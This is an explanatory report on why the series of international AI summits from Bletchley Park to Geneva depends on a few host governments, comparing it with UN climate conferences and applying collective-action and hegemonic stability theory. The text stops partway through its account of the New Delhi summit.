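# Why international AI summits depend on a few leading countries

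## What a summit series is and what it takes to keep one going

A summit series is a run of high-level meetings on one subject, each hosted by a government, with no founding treaty. Governments have used the format for nuclear security, conduct in cyberspace and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. It lets ministers and heads of government start talking before anyone has agreed on a treaty, or on whether there should be one. The drawback is that no government has to hold the next meeting.

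*Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) ranks groupings of states by how formal they are. A formal organisation has a treaty, at least three member states and a permanent secretariat, whose staff organise meetings, keep records and track commitments. An informal organisation, such as the G8 group of large economies, has members who share an idea of why they meet, but it has no treaty or independent secretariat. A conference series is less formal still, because the people who attend are the organiser's guests rather than members. According to Vabulas and Snidal, states choose the looser forms when they want speed, flexibility or weak enforcement, and a conference series can later grow into an informal organisation.

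The AI summits are a series of this looser kind. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited 27 countries and the European Union. Later summits took place in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The think tank IAPS reports in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that delegates from more than 100 countries attended the New Delhi summit. The fifth summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The summits were originally about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in use at the time, but later hosts have widened the subject.

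### How a treaty body differs

The yearly UN climate conferences, by contrast, were created by a treaty. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992, and Article 7, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, established the Conference of the Parties, or COP. The parties must meet every year unless they jointly decide otherwise, regularly review the treaty's implementation, and adopt financial rules. A single country can request an extra session, which takes place if a third of the parties support the request within six months.

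Under the draft rules in UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), a session takes place at the secretariat's seat unless the parties arrange something else. The secretariat drafts the agenda in agreement with the conference president, and any party may propose an item. Unfinished business goes onto the next agenda automatically. The presidency normally rotates among the five UN regional groups.

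The climate conference can therefore have a date long before it has a host. UNFCCC's *Dates and venues of future sessions* (2025), a draft decision for the conference in Belém, Brazil, lists exact dates for sessions as far ahead as November 2031. It names hosts only for 2026 and 2027 and includes a call for offers to host in 2028. An AI summit, by contrast, has no date until a government volunteers to host it.

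The UNFCCC also has a budget. Its *Administrative, financial and institutional matters* (2025) recommended about €81.5 million in core funding for 2026 and 2027, enough for 201 staff posts, and included a scale of contributions for the parties.

The AI summits have none of this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo informed by a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, describes the choice of host as ad hoc. The host has generally decided whom to invite, and it sets the agenda, so the subject of each meeting has followed the host's priorities. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* makes the same observation about all four summits so far, whose subjects ranged from existential risk at Bletchley to development and inclusion at New Delhi. A topic that one host cared about can disappear at the next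 meeting because no rule carries it over.

A treaty body also needs willing governments, so the contrast should not be overstated. The climate secretariat is small, and The Global Observatory's *Whose COP Is It Anyway?* (2026) attributes most of the political work to the rotating presidency, which is usually the host country. Not all parties pay on time, and the budget document records concern about unpaid contributions and the cash-flow problems they cause. It also projects about €143 million for supplementary activities, far more than the core budget, from a fund that depends on voluntary contributions. The procedural rules were still formally a draft in November 2025, thirty years after the parties began applying them.

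The climate treaty provides a fallback location for its conferences if countries can't agree on a host, but AI summits have no such fallback. In 2025, Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host the following year's climate conference, and for some time neither would give way. If they hadn't reached a compromise, the conference would have gone to Bonn, where the treaty's secretariat is based, according to the BBC's *Turkey set to host COP31 after reaching compromise with Australia*.

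### The work between meetings

A two-day summit takes a year or more to prepare, and when a series has no secretariat, some government has to volunteer for each part of the work.

To keep going, a summit series first has to find its next host. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* noted that there were no public plans for anything after it. Finding a host for 2027 went more smoothly. In June 2025 the Swiss government declared its intention to host and told its ministries to work with India, the next host in line (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). By January 2026 it had secured funding, though it left the final decision to the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). In February the Swiss president announced in New Delhi that Geneva was ready and spoke of working with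 the Emirates as the host after that (Swissinfo, 2026). That is two years' notice, about what a well-run organisation would give, and it was possible because one government put itself forward early.

Someone also has to pay for the summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs, which is not much for a rich state. The estimate covers the event itself, while several ministries share the preparatory work, which a former head of the physics laboratory CERN coordinates. Money is probably not scarce, at least for countries like Switzerland. Senior officials' time and the willingness to use up diplomatic goodwill to get other governments to sign seem harder to find.

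The host uses most of that credit to get the text agreed. Sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit for heads of state or government, draft the declaration and take it to other capitals, and much of the bargaining happens before any leader arrives. Velasco and Martinet's memo links the sherpas' success to the host's standing. When a president or prime minister has a visible personal stake in the meeting, the sherpas can use that to get commitments from other participants. The early hosts also had expertise in the safety and governance of advanced AI, which later hosts may not have to the same degree.

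The last job is checking old promises, and it is the easiest one to drop. At Seoul, AI companies agreed to present risk-management frameworks in Paris. A promise like that has force only if the Paris organisers ask for the frameworks and somebody reads them. Hosts have little incentive to follow up, since they get attention for new announcements and very little for auditing the last host's. Velasco saw another difficulty in the widening scope of the meetings, because commitments on many topics pile up from summit to summit and it gets hard to say what everyone has agreed to.

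A secretariat would normally do this checking. The cheaper substitute is a troika, in which the past, present and next hosts work together, as they do in the G20 group of major economies. A troika passes on knowledge without creating an institution, but Velasco and colleagues note that records become patchy and knowledge is lost as hosts change. A permanent staff also has drawbacks. It needs funding and negotiation, and a tightly regulated summit may be less attractive to the leaders whose personal interest made the early meetings work. According to the memo, sustained political will matters more than any particular design, which suggests that a secretariat cannot replace governments that have lost interest.

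### Continuity and momentum

When people say a summit series is "keeping going", they often mean either that it has continuity or that it has momentum. A series has continuity if the next meeting takes place and participants carry on the work begun at the last one. It has momentum if its meetings keep producing new commitments that participants then carry out. A series can easily have continuity without momentum. It can meet every year, keep its working groups running and publish a declaration each time, while nobody does anything differently as a result.

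The literature on the AI summits tends to treat continuity and momentum as the same thing. The 2025 memo, for instance, lists the regular meetings under "sustaining momentum", although they are evidence of continuity. The memo also cites the company commitments made at Seoul, which are evidence of momentum.

In a July 2026 update of the earlier memo, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) noted that participation in the summit series was growing and that hosts had been announced through 2028. They also found that the series still relied on agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, and judged that this limited its long-term effect on policy. A consultation ahead of the Geneva summit, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), found clear frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation. This finding reflects the views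 of interested people and does not measure how many promises governments and companies have kept. Still, both sources suggest that the meetings are fairly secure for now, while their results are in more doubt.

### The claim, in three strengths

This report tests the claim that such a series depends on a vanguard, the few states that provide most of the money and effort needed to start and sustain an initiative. The claim has weaker and stronger versions, and people often present evidence for a weak version as if it supported a strong one.

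The weak form of the claim, that somebody must always host, is nearly true by definition for a summit series. The evidence against it would be a series that kept meeting when no government offered to host, perhaps because an international organisation convened everyone at its headquarters. Confirming the weak form teaches us little. It is more useful to find out whether willing hosts are scarce. The AI summits do not look short of them at the moment, as the next two hosts have already been announced.

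The middle form of the claim is that a few states do most of the work. The evidence against it would be many states sharing the hosting, funding, drafting and follow-up over the years, with no small group recurring. Testing the claim means checking whether the *same* few states recur over several years. Every summit has a host that does most of that year's work, so any single year will seem to confirm the claim, and if each new host then counts as a member of the vanguard, nothing could ever refute it. On hosting alone, the AI series gives the claim little support. Its six past and announced meetings have involved six governments (the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates), and only Britain and India have been involved in two. Britain helped South Korea organise the Seoul summit, and India co-chaired the Paris summit with France a year before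 hosting its own. However, hosting is only the most visible part of the work, and a small group could still be doing most of the drafting and follow-up while the hosts change.

The strong form of the claim is that a summit series ends or loses its purpose when its leading states stop supporting it. A series that kept serving its original purpose after its founders withdrew would be direct evidence against this. So would a series that collapsed while its leading states were still willing to pay for it, since something else must have caused the collapse.

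The strong form of the claim is hard to test for two reasons. First, "loses its purpose" could describe almost any change of agenda, so the purpose has to be the one that participants stated at the outset. A series that adds topics while continuing its original work has not lost its purpose. Second, a government may leave because a series has already stopped being useful or has finished what it set out to do. The vanguard's departure would then coincide with the end of the series without causing it.

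### Why these cases

The AI summits alone cannot settle the matter. The series is only three years old and is still running, so it offers no example of the ending that the strong claim predicts. Other series have lasted longer or have already ended.

The Nuclear Security Summits (2010 to 2016) and the London Process on cyberspace (2011 to 2017) both ended, so it is possible to examine who was doing the work beforehand and whether that had changed. Looking only at series that ended would be a poor test, since almost any of them will turn out to have had a leading state that lost interest at some point. The comparison therefore includes the G7, which has met for about half a century without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. Unlike the AI summits, the G7 has fixed members who take turns hosting in a set order, so its survival may owe more to those rules than to any one country's effort.

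The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits on military AI, are middle powers, meaning countries with significant diplomatic and economic influence that are not great powers. South Korea also partnered with Britain on a 2023 accord relevant to the AI summits. If countries of this size can keep a series going, the leading group need not include a superpower, and depending on a few leaders is less worrying for a series whose largest participants may disagree or stay away.

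These few cases are not a random sample. They leave out initiatives that never reached a second meeting, which are hard to trace because they left little evidence. Those may well be the most common kind of failure, so a comparison of series that lasted several years will understate how often no one comes forward to keep a series going.

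## Why a few states may sustain what a large group cannot

Economists and political scientists have long used the idea of a public good to explain why nobody comes forward to sustain something that many governments want. A public good, such as clean air, is a benefit that everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. A state that enjoys the benefit but leaves others to provide it is a free rider, and if every state tries to free ride, nobody provides the good. The same theory can explain why a few states will sometimes provide it for everyone.

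### Olson on small and large groups

The American economist Mancur Olson gave the argument its general form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He wrote, in a passage Ostrom quotes, that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless their group is quite small or has some way of coercing or rewarding its members. This contradicted what scholars had often assumed, that people with a common interest would act on it.

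Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, illustrates the reasoning with farmers who grow the same crop. They all gain from a tariff on imports, but each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for the tariff, and his own dues are very unlikely to decide the outcome. When two large firms dominate an industry, each gets half of whatever its lobbying wins, which may be reason enough to lobby alone. Each also notices what the other does, so they can bargain. In a group of a million, each member gets only a millionth of the gain, and the others don't change what they do when one member drops out.

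Summits fall between the small and large groups in Olson's theory, which is not very definite about groups of intermediate size. A hundred governments are too many for each to bargain with every other, but few enough that everyone can see who hosted and who stayed away.

Olson argued that in unequal groups, the member that wants a shared good most will provide some of it for its own benefit, and the others, who receive that amount for free, may then add nothing. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and gave military alliances and international organisations as examples. If he was right, the states with the most at stake in a summit series should expect to contribute more than their share.

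*Paradox of group size* (Oliver, 2014) cites empirical research that conflicts with Olson's conclusion about size, and argues that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. Part of the disagreement is about what the group is sharing. Olson's illustration divides a fixed gain, so each of ten members gets a tenth, but many public goods are not divided this way. A published scientific report on AI risks is just as useful to officials in Seoul when a hundred other governments read it too. Extra beneficiaries don't add to the cost of such a good, and a larger group is more likely to include a few states that care enough to pay for it. Whether the good is provided then depends more on how many states are needed to pay for it than on how many benefit.

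### One leader or several

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s ran so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. He thought the task required exactly one country: "There has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer" (quoted in Stone, Slantchev and London, *Choosing How to Cooperate*, 2008). Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open world economy depends on a hegemon, a state so much stronger than the rest that it gains by providing stability on its own.

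Stone and colleagues point out that the theory generalised from two cases, British dominance in the late 1800s and American dominance around the 1950s. They call it "rather thoroughly discredited" because later tests on trade gave mixed results. Two cases are weak evidence for a general law, but they show that a dominant state and an open economy have sometimes coincided.

The political scientist Robert Keohane made the best-known reply in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that American dominance had shrunk and that neither Europe nor Japan was likely to take over, and asked how cooperation could continue without a hegemon. He argued that a dominant state may have to build institutions, but once built, these institutions help other states adjust their policies to one another. Governments also know that they will meet again, so a country that breaks its word today risks losing cooperation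 later. Looking back 31 years later in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled that he had also expected American "egoism" to make the country less willing to invest in leadership.

Keohane's reply is only limited reassurance for the AI summits, because he was writing about trade, money and oil, where states had already built up rules and organisations. The summits have no treaty or secretariat, so if a leading state left, the others would have much less to rely on.

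Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that the theory holds only if the issue at stake is a public good and states are incapable of collective action. He doubted the second assumption in particular, arguing that a few states acting together could replace the hegemon. In some of his models, a hegemon's decline even left the group as a whole better off, with the gains shared more fairly. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, explains that as the leader shrinks, the next-largest states grow and come to see that the public good will disappear unless they contribute. They could free ride only while another state was big enough to provide it alone.

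In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed with Snidal that a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation, but they called his argument for this ill-founded and proposed a different model.

Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, model a world in which the lead passes from country to country and the leading country decides in each period whether trade follows rules or power. In their model, only a hegemon will make the effort to set up the rules. A weaker leader may still keep rules it has inherited, because it expects to lose its lead one day and does not want to face a successor without them. This requires countries to be patient, the lead to change hands often enough, and the rules to be moderately hard to create. If the rules are very easy to rebuild, each leader drops them when that suits it and leaves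 a later one to restore them.

Rebuilding a summit series costs little money. If the model's logic applies to summits, leaders have less reason to keep a series alive through a bad year than they would a trade system. But the model is about trade, and a lapsed series might also lose working relationships that take years to restore. Carvalho and colleagues also find that two leaders of similar weight have more trouble sustaining rules than several smaller leaders do. Part of their explanation is that large economies can exploit their market power, which has no obvious counterpart in hosting a meeting. The other part, that each of two leaders can leave the work to the other, seems to apply more readily to summits.

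### The smallest group that gains

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, gave a way to work out how many contributors a good requires. He studied either-or choices in which each person's decision affects everyone else, such as whether a hockey player wears a helmet. He used k for the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. The members gain less than the free riders, and may resent them, but are still better off than if none of them cooperated. Political scientists call such a coalition a k-group.

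Suppose 30 states are deciding whether to support a summit series. Each supporter gives up an amount c, and its support gives all 30 states, including itself, a benefit b. Because b is smaller than c, no state will support the series alone. With m supporters, each supporter ends up with m·b − c and each bystander with m·b. The size of the k-group is the smallest whole number k for which k·b is at least c. If b is 1 and c is 3.5, k is 4.

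| Number of supporters | Each supporter nets | Each bystander gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 30 | 26.5 | (none left) |

With four supporters, each comes out 0.5 ahead, while the 26 bystanders get 4 each and contribute nothing. If one of the four leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they have good reason to stop. Everyone would then get zero, including the state that left, which gives each of the four a reason to stay. With five supporters, each nets 1.5, but one that drops out collects 4 as a bystander because the other four still gain by continuing. A group of five therefore tends to shrink to four.

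Four supporters can keep the series going, but they provide far less than would be best for everyone. Each additional supporter would pay 3.5 and add 30 in benefits across the whole group, so if every state paid, each would net 26.5. The theory explains how a few states can sustain the series, but it doesn't guarantee that they will provide much.

States that would never join one at a time might join as a bloc. Four bystanders who already receive 4 each would each receive 8 if they all became supporters, or 4.5 after contributing 3.5. Schelling noticed that in many real cases the first few supporters add more than later ones do. A first coalition can then be what he called "too large", leaving the remaining states with too little to gain from forming a second.

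His examples also show when outsiders matter. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough members to share the cost, however many others use the light. But if whaling crews agree to limit their catch, outsiders can ruin the agreement by catching the whales that members leave. Holding a summit or publishing a scientific assessment is more like building the lighthouse. An agreement not to build certain AI systems would be more like the whaling limit, and four states could not sustain it if the main developers were in other countries.

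### Choosing the payers and keeping them

The arithmetic gives the size of the group but not its members. Thirty identical states can form 27,405 different groups of four, and each state would prefer one that leaves it out. The philosopher Russell Hardin warns in *The Free Rider Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that such a subgroup has a collective action problem of its own. Hausken and Plümper (1997) reach a similar result with game theory in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*. Several leaders can jointly replace a hegemon, but more than one combination of leaders is stable, and the leaders disagree about which of them should contribute.

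Bailin asked the same question about the theory: how do states know they belong to the contributing group, and why don't they defect? For the G7, she lists six mechanisms. Power is concentrated in a few countries, and those countries identify with the group. They admit only capitalist democracies, prepare each meeting together, meet on a regular schedule and keep a record of what they did. A summit series with a new host and guest list each time has to settle membership again before every summit.

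Hardin adds that supporters cannot punish free riders by stopping work without harming themselves, and that the harm depends on the size of the group. If four supporters cancel the summit, each gives up 0.5 while every bystander loses 4, so their threat to cancel is fairly believable. Ten supporters would each give up 6.5, so bystanders would have reason to doubt that they would carry out the threat.

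Repeated summits can give a government a reason to keep supporting them. At any single summit, a supporter does better by leaving at the last minute and relying on the other three, since it gets 3 instead of 0.5. But if the others then stop for good, leaving brings 3 once and nothing afterwards, while staying brings 0.5 every time. Staying is then the better choice only if the government values each future summit at five-sixths or more of the one before it. A government that expects to lose the next election may well value future summits less than that.

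Stone and colleagues combined public goods and repeated interaction in one model. The largest state proposes a coalition and a level of effort, and the others decide whether to go along, knowing that if they shirk, they will lose cooperation later. If the leader demands a lot, some states stay out. A very large leader tends to build institutions and ends up with a narrow coalition whose members contribute a great deal. As the leader's strength declines, participation generally rises, but members contribute less.

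High attendance is therefore weak evidence that a summit series is healthy. More than 100 countries sent delegates to New Delhi, but in this model, wide participation is expected when members promise little. This result depends on which equilibria are considered. Repeated games of this type have infinitely many, and Stone and colleagues studied those in which every coalition member makes the same effort. They therefore left out coalitions in which one member does most of the work, which is the situation that worries people about summits.

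In their model, an institution is an investment that speeds up the game, so that members notice broken promises sooner and settle disputes faster. The trade agreement GATT had no enforcement powers before 1995, but it still helped cooperation by making clear what governments expected of one another. By the same reasoning, even a public register of summit commitments might help states cooperate.

### Why prestige helps, and what it costs

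So far b has stood for a public benefit, but a summit may not provide one. The political scientist John Conybeare raised this objection about free trade. He argued that it was not a public good because a country can use tariffs and quotas to shut out particular trading partners, and one country's gains can come at another's expense. Hausken and Plümper partly agree, but they consider trade neither a pure public good nor a pure private one, because governments can exclude others but have to spend money and political effort to do it.

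A summit is even easier to close off than a market, because the host can leave a country off the guest list and only so many leaders can speak. The summit itself is therefore not a public good, so b has to stand for what it produces: published findings, agreed methods for testing AI systems, or a lower risk of accidents that cross borders. Members could keep some of these benefits to themselves, for instance by sharing test results only with one another. That would weaken the free-rider problem, since states that did not contribute would go without, but it would also defeat the purpose wherever the danger comes from states outside the group.

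Hosts also receive attention, which bystanders do not. Olson called a reward that goes only to contributors a selective incentive. Suppose that supporting the series brings each supporter prestige worth 2. The net cost falls from 3.5 to 1.5, and k falls from 4 to 2. Two supporters now gain 0.5 each. A third state would still rather stay out, but joining would leave it only 0.5 worse off, instead of 2.5, so a little persuasion might be enough. If the prestige were worth more than 2.5, a state would gain by hosting alone and the free-rider problem would disappear.

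This may explain why the AI summits have found hosts so far in advance. But two supporters provide half as much as four, so each bystander now gets 2. Prestige has made the series easier to sustain and has also allowed it to continue with less substance.

It also gives the host a motive to change the agenda. Suppose the host, one of the two supporters, can choose a different agenda that is worth only 0.5 to each state but 3 in prestige to itself, perhaps because the topics are popular at home. Its own result rises from 0.5 to 1, while every bystander's falls from 2 to 1.5 and the other supporter breaks even. The host hasn't cheated anybody and has still contributed its full share. The other states can hardly object, because they need somebody to host. The changing agendas of the AI summits are compatible with this pattern.

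In the extreme case, b is zero. A government that values the prestige at more than 3.5 will still host, so the series can continue indefinitely without producing anything useful to the other participants. Having more willing hosts would not solve this problem.

Prestige may not be a dependable reward either. Hardin observes that private rewards lose their effect when people can get them elsewhere, and gives the example of American unions, which attracted members with cheap insurance until employers began to offer it. A government that hosts an AI summit mainly for the attention could get it by hosting a sports tournament or a different summit instead.

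### What leading states do besides pay

In the model, a supporter only pays. Real leaders also persuade others and draft texts, and some are not especially rich. Oran Young, a scholar of international institutions, distinguished three kinds of leadership in a 1991 article on how governments create such institutions. Structural leaders turn their state's power into bargaining leverage through threats and rewards. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to frame the issues, broker deals and find wording that everyone can accept. Intellectual leaders supply ideas that shape how others understand the problem. Young was describing individuals, who may or may not act for a powerful government.

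Each kind affects a different part of the calculation. Power can change how much another state loses by staying out. Skill reduces the effort of reaching an agreement, which is part of c. Ideas can change what governments believe b to be, though usually slowly. A middle power has little of the first kind, but it can have good diplomats or respected scientists. This is the main theoretical reason to think that countries such as South Korea or the Netherlands could lead a series of summits.

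Olson was sceptical about how far a leader's skill alone could go. In a passage that Hausken and Plümper quote, he granted that a trusted or feared leader who can guess who is bluffing may arrange a better outcome for everyone. But he thought that in a sufficiently large group, such a leader could not get close to the best amount of the collective good through voluntary bargains.

Powerful states do not always want to lead. Koremenos (2015), in *The Role of State Leadership in the Incidence of International Governance*, defines leadership narrowly as putting forward the first draft of an agreement and staying in control of the later ones. She asks why powerful states do this for arms control and not for human rights, and attributes the difference to the problems that states face in each field. In some negotiations, states disagree about who should get what and also need to settle on a common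 arrangement, while in others they only have the disagreement. A first draft is presumably most valuable where everyone needs a common arrangement, since it can become the version they converge on.

Koremenos's definition is useful for judging summits because it relies on something observable. A host may provide only its name and a conference centre while officials from another country write the declaration. By her definition, the second country is the leader, and counting hosts would miss it.

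### The case for small groups and the case against

The political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992 for cooperation among a few states, and the journalist Moisés Naím popularized it in 2009, according to Patrick's *The New “New Multilateralism”*. Naím advised bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. For trade, he suggested the G20 members, which could make a deal among themselves and let others join. He saw little point in waiting for talks among nearly all the world's countries, which had been failing for years.

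Stone and colleagues cite Kahler's article for the view that multilateral cooperation generally works only in small groups of intensive cooperators. But Kahler was also interested in how large conferences cope with their numbers, for example by handing the bargaining to smaller bodies. On that reading, a small group can work inside a large meeting instead of replacing it.

Patrick favours small groups on balance because they are quick and flexible and let governments experiment. He acknowledges that, when he wrote, there was little concrete evidence that they get better results than formal organisations. Small groups also let powerful states choose the forum that suits them, weaken the bodies they bypass and answer to fewer people. When a group solves the free-rider problem by keeping the benefits for its members, it turns a public good into a club good, which leaves poorer countries worse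 served.

Countries can avoid choosing between a small group and a large one by starting small and adding members. The United States and a handful of like-minded countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Any country could join if it endorsed the principles the founders had already set. Patrick sees this as an advantage for the founders, because their purpose is more likely to survive as membership grows. Newcomers might see it less favorably, since they had no part in writing the rules.

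An older complaint is that leaders exploit followers. Snidal distinguished a benevolent version of hegemonic theory, in which the leader bears extra costs for everyone, from a coercive one, in which it makes others pay. Olson argued the reverse of the older complaint, that small states exploit large ones. Both complaints can be true of the same summit, though they seem to contradict each other, if the host pays most of the bill and in return sets the agenda.

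Followers still have some influence. Prantl (2014), in *Taming Hegemony*, argues that informal groups can give weaker states more of a voice than large organisations do, because each participant counts for more in a small group. He also thinks that followers can withdraw their consent if a leader stops delivering. This influence is available only to states in the group.

*Centrifugal forces in a hegemonic environment* (Schoeller, 2021) examines what smaller states do when they stop trusting a leader. After Germany's 2017 election, several northern members of the eurozone began to fear that Berlin would make concessions to France on sharing financial risks. They had been free riding on Germany's defence of strict budget rules. When that defence began to look unreliable, they helped to form the New Hanseatic League, a public coalition of eight countries, to argue for the rules themselves. Schoeller,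 who based this account on 26 interviews with officials, stresses that leaving the euro would have been ruinously expensive, so speaking up was the only option left. By contrast, a government that loses faith in the hosts of a summit series can leave with almost no penalty. It can send a junior minister to the next summit, and its withdrawal may go unnoticed until the declaration lacks signatures.

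## The AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva

The gap between AI summits has grown each time, from six months between Bletchley Park and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. The summits have also become much larger, and the safety of advanced AI, the reason for holding the first one, is no longer central to the agenda.

| Summit | Date | Host or co-chairs | Who took part or endorsed | Main result |
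|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration | Agreement to study the risks of advanced AI together |
| Seoul | May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | 16 AI companies made safety commitments | Company commitments; interim scientific report |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France and India | Participants from over 100 countries; about 60 governments signed, without the United States or Britain | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
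| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | About 118 countries took part; 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency endorsed | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair by the Emirati account | Still to come | Planned theme: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Still to come | Still to come |

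### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government wanted a dialogue that could rise above commercial and strategic rivalry, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Britain invited China, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa counts 29 endorsers, which fits the 27 invited countries plus Britain and the European Union. The endorsers agreed to identify shared safety risks and build a common scientific understanding of them.

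In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lists three ambitions for the early summits. Governments would strengthen the science of advanced AI's risks, the leading companies would present and improve their safety plans at the summits, and the meetings would build towards cooperation on dangers that cross borders. He wrote with hindsight, but these ambitions match what the declaration's endorsers undertook, so they are a fair standard for judging whether the series has kept its purpose.

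The United States and Britain also announced their own AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American one on the first day of the summit, and Britain followed a day later. CSIS describes the American institute as the more practical of the two, since its job was to turn an existing risk framework into tests and technical guidance that US agencies could use. The British institute was to concentrate on research and share its findings with both friends and competitors. Seven leading AI developers from France, Britain and the United States agreed to let the British institute test their next models before release.

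The next two hosts had already been chosen when the Bletchley summit ended. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit with Britain in spring 2024 to check progress on the declaration, and France would hold the next full summit that autumn, though it took place in February 2025. CSIS noted that Britain had considerable freedom to set an agenda that suited its national goals, and expected South Korea and France to have the same freedom.

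South Korea made little use of that freedom. The Seoul summit, which Britain helped to organise, kept to the original subject, with an interim version of the scientific report and safety commitments from 16 companies.

### What changed in Paris

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover innovation and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, followed with a €200 billion investment fund. Safety work continued, but the host had largely stopped organising it. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account for RUSI, the organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. Other participating organisations hastily arranged the presentations of safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, and held them in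 hotels around Paris.

The AI Action Summit's main text was its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covered only civilian uses of AI. Its signatories wanted wider access to AI and a "global dialogue" on its governance, and warned against market concentration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The summit also produced an observatory for AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*.

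Press counts of the governments that signed range from 58 in The Brussels Times to 61 on the business platform Climate Action, with 60 in the Law Gazette. The Deccan Chronicle also reported 60, but only "so far", so some governments may have signed late. China and India signed, as did the European Union and the African Union, but the United States and Britain refused.

The American government gave no reasons for refusing. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had told the organisers to keep existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations out of the statement. He adds that many observers attributed the refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety and attacked burdensome regulation. He also warned other countries against relying on cheap technology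 from authoritarian states, the German broadcaster DW reported.

Britain's stated reasons were almost the opposite. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later a British minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word to a member of the House of Lords. Both pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government would disagree with.

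Outsiders have offered other explanations. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributes the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and to Britain's existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes the common explanation, that Britain wanted to avoid American tariffs, as convenient and looks for domestic causes instead. The government was then delaying its planned AI law indefinitely. These explanations are compatible with each other and with the official one. After Bletchley, CSIS had already doubted that Britain could diverge enough from the United States to act as an independent arbiter for long.

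France had turned the agenda of the Paris summit away from safety before the United States and Britain refused to sign, so their refusal can't have caused the change. The change therefore doesn't show that a series loses its purpose when its leading states withdraw. France had obvious reasons to prefer a meeting at which it could announce investment. American pressure may have weakened the text further, if the report in *The Times* is right. Britain, as the founder of the series, could have defended the original agenda in the year before the summit, but it is unclear whether it tried. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others who worked on AI safety had assumed that the hosts would respect that agenda.

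### New Delhi and its declaration

India co-chaired the Paris summit with France, and by the time the meeting ended, India was due to host the next one. Sharing the chair gave India a year's involvement before its own summit and meant that nobody had to search for the next host.

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. It was also a public event, with more than 500,000 visitors according to the broadcaster NewsX (2026). About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), compared with 28 at Bletchley.

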